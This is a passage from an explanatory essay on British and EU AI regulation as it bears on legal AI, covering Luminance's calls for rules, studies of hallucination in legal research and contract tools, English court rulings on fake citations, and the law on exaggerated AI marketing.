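A British company that sells AI in the EU must meet the EU Act even if the rules at home are lighter. Lighter British rules would save it money only on British sales, and a company with customers in both places may find it cheaper to build one product to the stricter standard. A separate British AI law could cost such a company more if it required different tests or paperwork.

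Being outside the EU already puts British companies at some disadvantages. Unlike a French competitor, a British provider of high-risk systems has to appoint a representative in the EU. The Act also gives SMEs priority in the sandboxes only if they have a registered office or branch in the EU. Britain can't remove these disadvantages without an agreement with the EU.

Shared technical standards would help more. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, argued on a panel in May 2025 that if international standards progress faster, it "won't matter quite so much how you regulate by jurisdiction". His example was ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Another panellist, Navrina Singh of Credo AI, doubted that such a general standard could reveal what goes wrong in a particular use.

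The US may matter more than Europe to the companies that gave evidence alongside Luminance. Speechmatics earned two-thirds of its revenue in the US, and Cleo did all its business there.

### Lord Holmes's reply

At the same conference, Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer who wants a central AI Authority, called the idea that lawmakers must choose between regulation and innovation "complete nonsense" (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). He said "right-size regulation" is good for innovators and investors as well as for citizens.

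His best example is the sandbox that the Financial Conduct Authority opened for financial technology companies in 2016. Hussey-Yeo accused the same regulator of killing innovation. Just under 100 countries have copied the sandbox, Holmes told the Lords in his June 2025 speech, *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. That doesn't prove the sandbox works, but economists at the Bank for International Settlements found in 2020 that companies which entered it went on to raise about 15% more capital than those which did not.

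The sandbox example helps Holmes less than it seems to. A sandbox makes existing rules easier to live with, so its success suggests that the ordinary rules were a burden. And nobody could object to "right-size" regulation, because the term excludes needlessly damaging rules by definition. But Holmes does establish that fewer rules are not always better for business. An investor may prefer a company that knows its obligations to one that is waiting to learn them, and Smith's evidence on copyright also supports this.

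Ministers now use similar language to support a different policy. Baroness Lloyd told the Lords in June 2026 that regulation and growth "are not a trade-off", according to Parallel Parliament (2026). She was promoting a bill that would let businesses in any sector test new products in sandboxes. Holmes would go further by giving the 2023 principles legal force.

### The committee's report and the government's answer

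In *AI and creative technology scaleups* (2025), published on 3 February, the committee warned that Britain could become an "incubator economy", where companies start before they sell up or move abroad. According to its announcement, *UK risks becoming an ‘incubator economy’ if we don’t take action* (2025), the barriers included scarce capital, difficulty in recruiting, and a culture that can be too averse to risk. Another was a "spaghetti" of government support schemes, so complicated that companies hire consultants to navigate them. The committee told ministers to merge schemes before launching new ones.

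The committee asked for clarity on AI regulation but did not ask for lighter rules. Hersey (2025) reported in *UK can achieve more AI scaleups if regulation is clarified, lawmakers say* that it wanted future regulation not to create further uncertainty, existing regulators to have the resources to oversee AI, and ministers to explain the purpose of their new Regulatory Innovation Office.

The government replied to the report in April 2025. When the Lords debated the report that June, Stowell called the reply supportive but "thin" because it mostly pointed to announcements still to come. Much of the debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025), was about pensions. Stowell said that pension funds supply 10% of venture capital in Britain and more than 70% in America. The minister, Baroness Jones, said that British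 defined contribution pensions, whose value depends on how their investments perform, hold only 0.5% of their money in unlisted British companies, compared with 5% or 6% in Australia. She promised pension reforms that could release £50 billion, and more lending and investment by the state-owned British Business Bank.

### Investment in Britain and the EU

Britain was well ahead of its neighbours in building large technology companies when the debate took place. By January 2025 it had produced 185 worth at least $1 billion, Jones said, more than France, Germany and Sweden together. Its AI sector had grown to more than 3,700 companies, 17% more than a year earlier. Most of the billion-dollar companies grew up before the EU had an AI law, and many of them while Britain was still a member, so it is hard to credit Britain's lighter rules for their success.

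The other trend in the debate counts against the argument that lighter rules help keep start-ups in Britain. Stowell reported that London had lost its place as Europe's leading technology hub in an index by the data company Dealroom. Paris, which is subject to the EU Act, overtook it. Mistral, a Paris company that makes general-purpose models, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a month after the Act's duties for such models began to apply.

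This does not show that strict rules attract money either. France has cheaper electricity, and Stowell mentioned electricity prices as a concern for investors in Britain. Since 2019 the French government has also persuaded insurers and other large institutions to commit billions to technology funds. The EU's high-risk duties, which are the expensive ones for a start-up, do not begin until December 2027, so investment figures from 2025 and 2026 can reflect only what investors expect those duties to cost.

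## What rules does Lightbody want for legal AI?

Lightbody has asked for regulation to stop companies exaggerating the AI in their products. This was one of two concerns she raised in 2024; the other was that general-purpose models invent answers. She has not proposed a rulebook for legal AI. She said only that guidelines for legal work should differ from those for self-driving cars, and did not say what they should contain.

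According to UKTN, her example of an invented answer was the fake case law that ChatGPT gave a New York lawyer. This is almost certainly *Mata v. Avianca*, in which lawyers for an injured passenger suing an airline cited six decisions that did not exist. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. Lightbody told Verdict that where "accuracy is paramount", as in law, it is key to avoid the hallucinations of "generalist models". She compared Luminance's model to a lawyer who has gone through law school and seen "millions and millions of documents".

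Lightbody wanted "tangible regulation" to address AI washing, so that buyers would know what they were getting. In her piece on the Seoul summit, she complained that providers were "slapping an AI label onto their product".

### Do specialist tools avoid hallucination?

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put 202 questions on US law to three products sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. They registered the questions in advance, so that they could not pick the ones the products got wrong, and graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on just over one question in six, and Westlaw's tool on a third. GPT-4, a general-purpose model,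 did worse, but unlike the legal products it could not search a database.

That search is the main safeguard in such products. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software first looks for relevant documents, then passes them to a language model along with the question. This makes an invented case less likely, but the model can still misread a real one. Westlaw's tool stated the opposite of what the Supreme Court had held in one case. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI offered a real case decided by someone else. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which was true only in that the links led to real documents.

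The products have changed since 2024, and so have their general-purpose rivals, which can now search the web. *VLAIR* (2025), a study by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT with three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 questions about US law. Lawyers and law librarians marked the answers without knowing which product had written them. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy, as did the legal products on average. The legal products scored six points higher for citing relevant and valid sources, which matters to a lawyer who has to check the answer.

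The underlying model can matter more than the legal database. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight research systems, each pairing one of two search methods with one of four general-purpose models, on questions about EU data protection law and Luxembourg's civil law. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or did not support. On the civil law questions, with the same keyword search, 8% of GPT-5's answers contained such a claim, compared with 46% of a small Llama model's. A buyer who knows only that a tool is "specialist" therefore knows little about how often it is wrong.

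Court records give Lightbody more support. According to *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), just over four hundred cases of fabricated citations had been reported at the time, and most came from consumer chatbots rather than commercial legal research platforms. Chatbots also have far more users, including people who cannot afford a lawyer, so the count does not give an error rate for either kind of tool. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that by October 2026 one public tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from that year. That month a US federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted copying propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

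### Errors in contracts

Luminance mainly sells software for contracts, where the model is given the text and does not have to recall a case. The danger is that it overlooks a clause, misstates one or makes one up. If its summary includes a liability cap that isn't in the contract, a company could be misled for months.

In *LegalHalluLens*, Yadav and Gurugubelli (2026) measured these errors in four general-purpose models on 510 commercial contracts, in which legal experts had marked 41 types of clause. GPT-5.2 missed 12% of the clauses that were present and reported a clause in 12% of the cases where there was none. Each model got some of the content wrong in 51% to 57% of the clauses it found. The rate was 65% to 74% for amounts and obligations, but 29% to 35% for dates.

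These figures sound worse than they are. Another AI model marked the extracts under a strict rubric that failed an extract for omitting a single exception, and most of the errors concerned a clause's scope rather than invented content. The study supports Lightbody's warning about general-purpose models in contract work, but it tested no legal products, so it cannot show that a specialist product would do better.

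Two studies from 2025 tested legal AI products on contracts. In February, Vals AI compared two products with lawyers at redlining, which means marking proposed changes on a draft. The lawyers scored 79.7%, Harvey Assistant 65.0% and Vincent AI 53.6%. The tools did better at extracting information from documents, where two of the four tested beat the lawyers. But none found all three passages that disclaimed a warranty when asked to list every one. Vendors could withdraw their results before publication, and LexisNexis did, so the published scores may overstate how well legal AI products perform overall.

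In September, LawNext (2025) reported on a comparison of 13 tools and a group of in-house lawyers on 30 drafting tasks. The general-purpose and legal tools produced reliable drafts at about the same rate (58.3% and 57.6%), according to HumanSignal, a company that took part in the evaluation. The legal tools warned of serious legal risks in 83% of the relevant drafts, compared with 55% for the general-purpose tools and none for the lawyers.

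Vendors publish more favourable evidence. LegalOn, which sells contract-review software, tested 11 models on 21 demanding guidelines. It argued in Artificial Lawyer's *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (2026) that leading models fail important review tasks on their own, but conceded that readers should treat a vendor's benchmark with some scepticism. LegalOn's product is a structured system built on general-purpose models, so its results support good engineering around a model more than a specialist model. LexisNexis also contrasted chatbots with industry-specific tools in a commentary for Fortune (2026), two years after researchers found that its own tool hallucinated on one question in six.

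None of these studies names Luminance among the products tested. The drafting comparison included one anonymous "long-standing enterprise legal-ai platform", which could belong to any of several companies. In the June 2026 press release on LawFuel, Luminance promised "market leading accuracy" for its contract model, Luna Crescent. It also claimed that the model answers up to four times faster than general-purpose AI (Robbie, 2026, *Luminance launches proprietary AI model designed specifically for contract analysis*).

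To catch errors, Luminance's software runs several models on a task, checks whether they agree, and passes the question to a human when confidence is low, according to Amplitude. This is a sensible precaution, but models trained on similar documents can agree on the same mistake, and only a test on real contracts would show how often that happens.

### A supplier contract under both systems

Suppose a manufacturer with offices in Leeds and Milan receives a draft contract from a supplier of pump parts. One clause would make the manufacturer cover some of the supplier's losses without limit. The manufacturer's software compares the draft with its standard terms, flags the clause and marks it up to add a £1 million cap.

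In Milan, the EU AI Act applies, but this use is not high-risk. The closest entry in Annex III covers AI that courts use to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. A company negotiating its own contract is doing neither. If the two companies later disputed the clause's meaning and an arbitrator used AI to settle it, the high-risk duties could apply once they take effect in December 2027. An arbitrator who used ordinary contract software for this could also take on the duties of a provider.

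The Act's duty to mark AI-generated text may still apply to the redline. The duty has an exception for systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter the user's input. Correcting a typing error clearly falls within the exception, but a new liability cap changes the meaning of the contract, so a provider would be unwise to rely on the exception in that case.

In Leeds, no AI-specific law applies, and English law does not reserve the drafting of ordinary commercial contracts to qualified lawyers. The purchasing manager could redline the contract with any chatbot, and a software company needs no licence to sell a tool that does this. Data protection law applies if the contract contains personal data, such as the names and contact details of the supplier's staff. The manufacturer must then have a lawful reason to process the data, and if the vendor handles it on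 the manufacturer's behalf, the two need a written contract governing how. The supplier may also have sent the draft under a confidentiality agreement that forbids pasting it into a public chatbot.

The rules change when a solicitor does the work, whether in a law firm or in the manufacturer's own legal department. Solicitors must give a competent service, keep the client's affairs confidential and answer for the work they supervise. If a law firm relies on the software and misses the unlimited liability, the manufacturer can sue the firm for negligence. If the purchasing manager misses it, the manufacturer will normally have to honour the contract it signed. The manufacturer might have a claim against the software company, but the licence probably limits that company's liability. If the manufacturer challenged the limit, the software company would normally have to show that it was reasonable.

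Neither system therefore requires makers of contract software to show how often their software is wrong. The sort of legal AI rule Lightbody wants could require them to test their products on a common set of contracts and publish the results, but she has not asked for this.

### Fake citations and AI law firms

English courts already take a firm line on invented cases, and it concerns the lawyer's conduct, whichever tool the lawyer used. Hausfeld's *AI for legal professionals* recounts an early example, *Harber v Commissioners for His Majesty's Revenue and Customs* (2023), in which a taxpayer without a lawyer cited nine supporting decisions that AI had fabricated.

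In June 2025 the High Court considered two cases together, *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun*, in which lawyers had put fake authorities before judges. In *Al-Haroun* a solicitor had relied on research by his own client, and 18 of the cases cited did not exist. The judges said that freely available tools such as ChatGPT cannot do reliable legal research. Lightbody gives the same warning, but unlike her, the judges have no product to sell. They also said that lawyers who use AI must check its results against authoritative sources. Those who don't risk punishments ranging from a public admonition to, in the worst cases, a referral to the police.

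The rulings do not exempt specialist tools. The law firm Hogan Lovells recommends tools that can retrieve and cite legal sources, but says a solicitor must still check that the answer follows from them. It also points to a 2026 Upper Tribunal decision on how qualified lawyers should supervise such work. The problem persists, and Singh (2026), in *AI hallucinations*, discusses two more English cases from this year, *Cork v Smith* and a family case. A University of Salford commentary accepts that the High Court was right to hold lawyers responsible, but argues that punishment is not enough and that law schools and regulators must teach people to verify AI output.

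These rulings are little help with the supplier contract, because no judge reads a redline unless the deal ends up in court. The supplier also has no reason to point out a mistake in its favour, while an opponent in litigation would want to look up every case.

A regulator can act earlier, as the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) did with Garfield.Law, a firm that helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. In 2025 the SRA authorised it as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services purely through AI. The system cannot propose case law, which the SRA considers a high-risk area for language models. It takes a step only if the client approves, named solicitors are responsible for everything it produces, and the firm must carry insurance. Garfield's co-founder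 Philip Young said in the International Bar Association's *UK's SRA takes unprecedented approach in authorising AI-enabled law firms* that the firm limits hallucinations by combining a language model with a system that follows fixed rules. The Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025) reports that Ian Jeffery, chief executive of the Law Society of England and Wales, welcomed the decision but stressed that solicitors remain accountable to clients whatever technology they use.

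This is close to the approach Lightbody favours. The conditions were fitted to one kind of legal work and needed no new statute. Removing case law from the system was simpler than setting an acceptable error rate. But the SRA could impose conditions because Garfield wanted to be a law firm, and it has no such power over a company that only sells software, such as Luminance.

### What the law says about AI washing

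Lightbody told Verdict that in March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission had fined "a company" $400,000 for misleading claims about its AI. The $400,000 was the total from settlements with two investment advisers (SEC, 2024). Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000, and neither admitted or denied the findings. Delphia had claimed that it used clients' data to make its AI better at predicting which companies would succeed, when it had no such capability. Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor".

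Both firms broke rules for investment advisers, so the case is a poor guide to how the law treats exaggerated claims about software. A better example came after Lightbody's interview, in September 2024, when the US Federal Trade Commission announced a $193,000 settlement with DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the commission, the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's.

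The UK already bans false claims of this kind, though no law mentions AI washing by name. Which rules apply depends on who is buying:

- **Consumers.** The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 prohibits misleading claims to consumers. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine offenders up to 10% of worldwide turnover without going to court.
- **Businesses.** The Business Protection from Misleading Marketing Regulations 2008 prohibit advertising that deceives traders and is likely to affect what they buy. A breach can be a crime, but the authority cannot use its new power to fine here. A buyer who signed because of a false statement can also sue for misrepresentation.
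- **Advertising in general.** The Advertising Standards Authority's code covers companies' own websites and advertisements aimed at businesses. Advertisers must hold evidence for factual claims before they publish them. The authority can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot fine anyone.

EU law likewise protects consumers under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and traders under the Misleading and Comparative Advertising Directive. National authorities and courts enforce both, and member states may give traders more protection than the second directive requires. The AI Act adds little, because whether it applies depends on what a system does, regardless of how the system is labelled.

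Lightbody's call for regulation against AI washing therefore makes more sense as a call for enforcement and guidance. Luminance's customers are businesses, for whom public enforcement is weakest in the UK. Guidance could set out what a vendor needs to prove before using words such as "hallucination-free". Setting that standard is hard because a claim can be accurate about links and still mislead a lawyer about answers, as the LexisNexis advertisement shows. A sector law could go further and restrict the phrase "hallucination-free" itself, much as the Automated Vehicles Act restricts misleading marketing of cars that cannot drive themselves.

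### What Luminance stands to gain

Luminance sells an alternative to general-purpose models, so it gains when lawyers distrust ChatGPT. It can also gain from regulation, because each new rule about what contracts must contain gives its compliance product more to check. The product launched on 8 July 2025 and checks contracts against company policies, sanctions lists and laws, as Business Weekly's *Luminance expands AI power play with Compliance module launch* (2025) reported. It can flag, for example, that a contract covered by DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, gives the customer too few rights to audit a supplier.

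Luminance released its compliance product more than a year after Lightbody spoke to Verdict and commented on the Seoul summit, so the product is weak evidence of her motives at the time. Luminance was already selling its specialist model, and her warning about ChatGPT also advertised that model. But stricter rules on AI washing would also apply to Luminance, which would need evidence for "market leading accuracy" that could satisfy a regulator as well as a customer.
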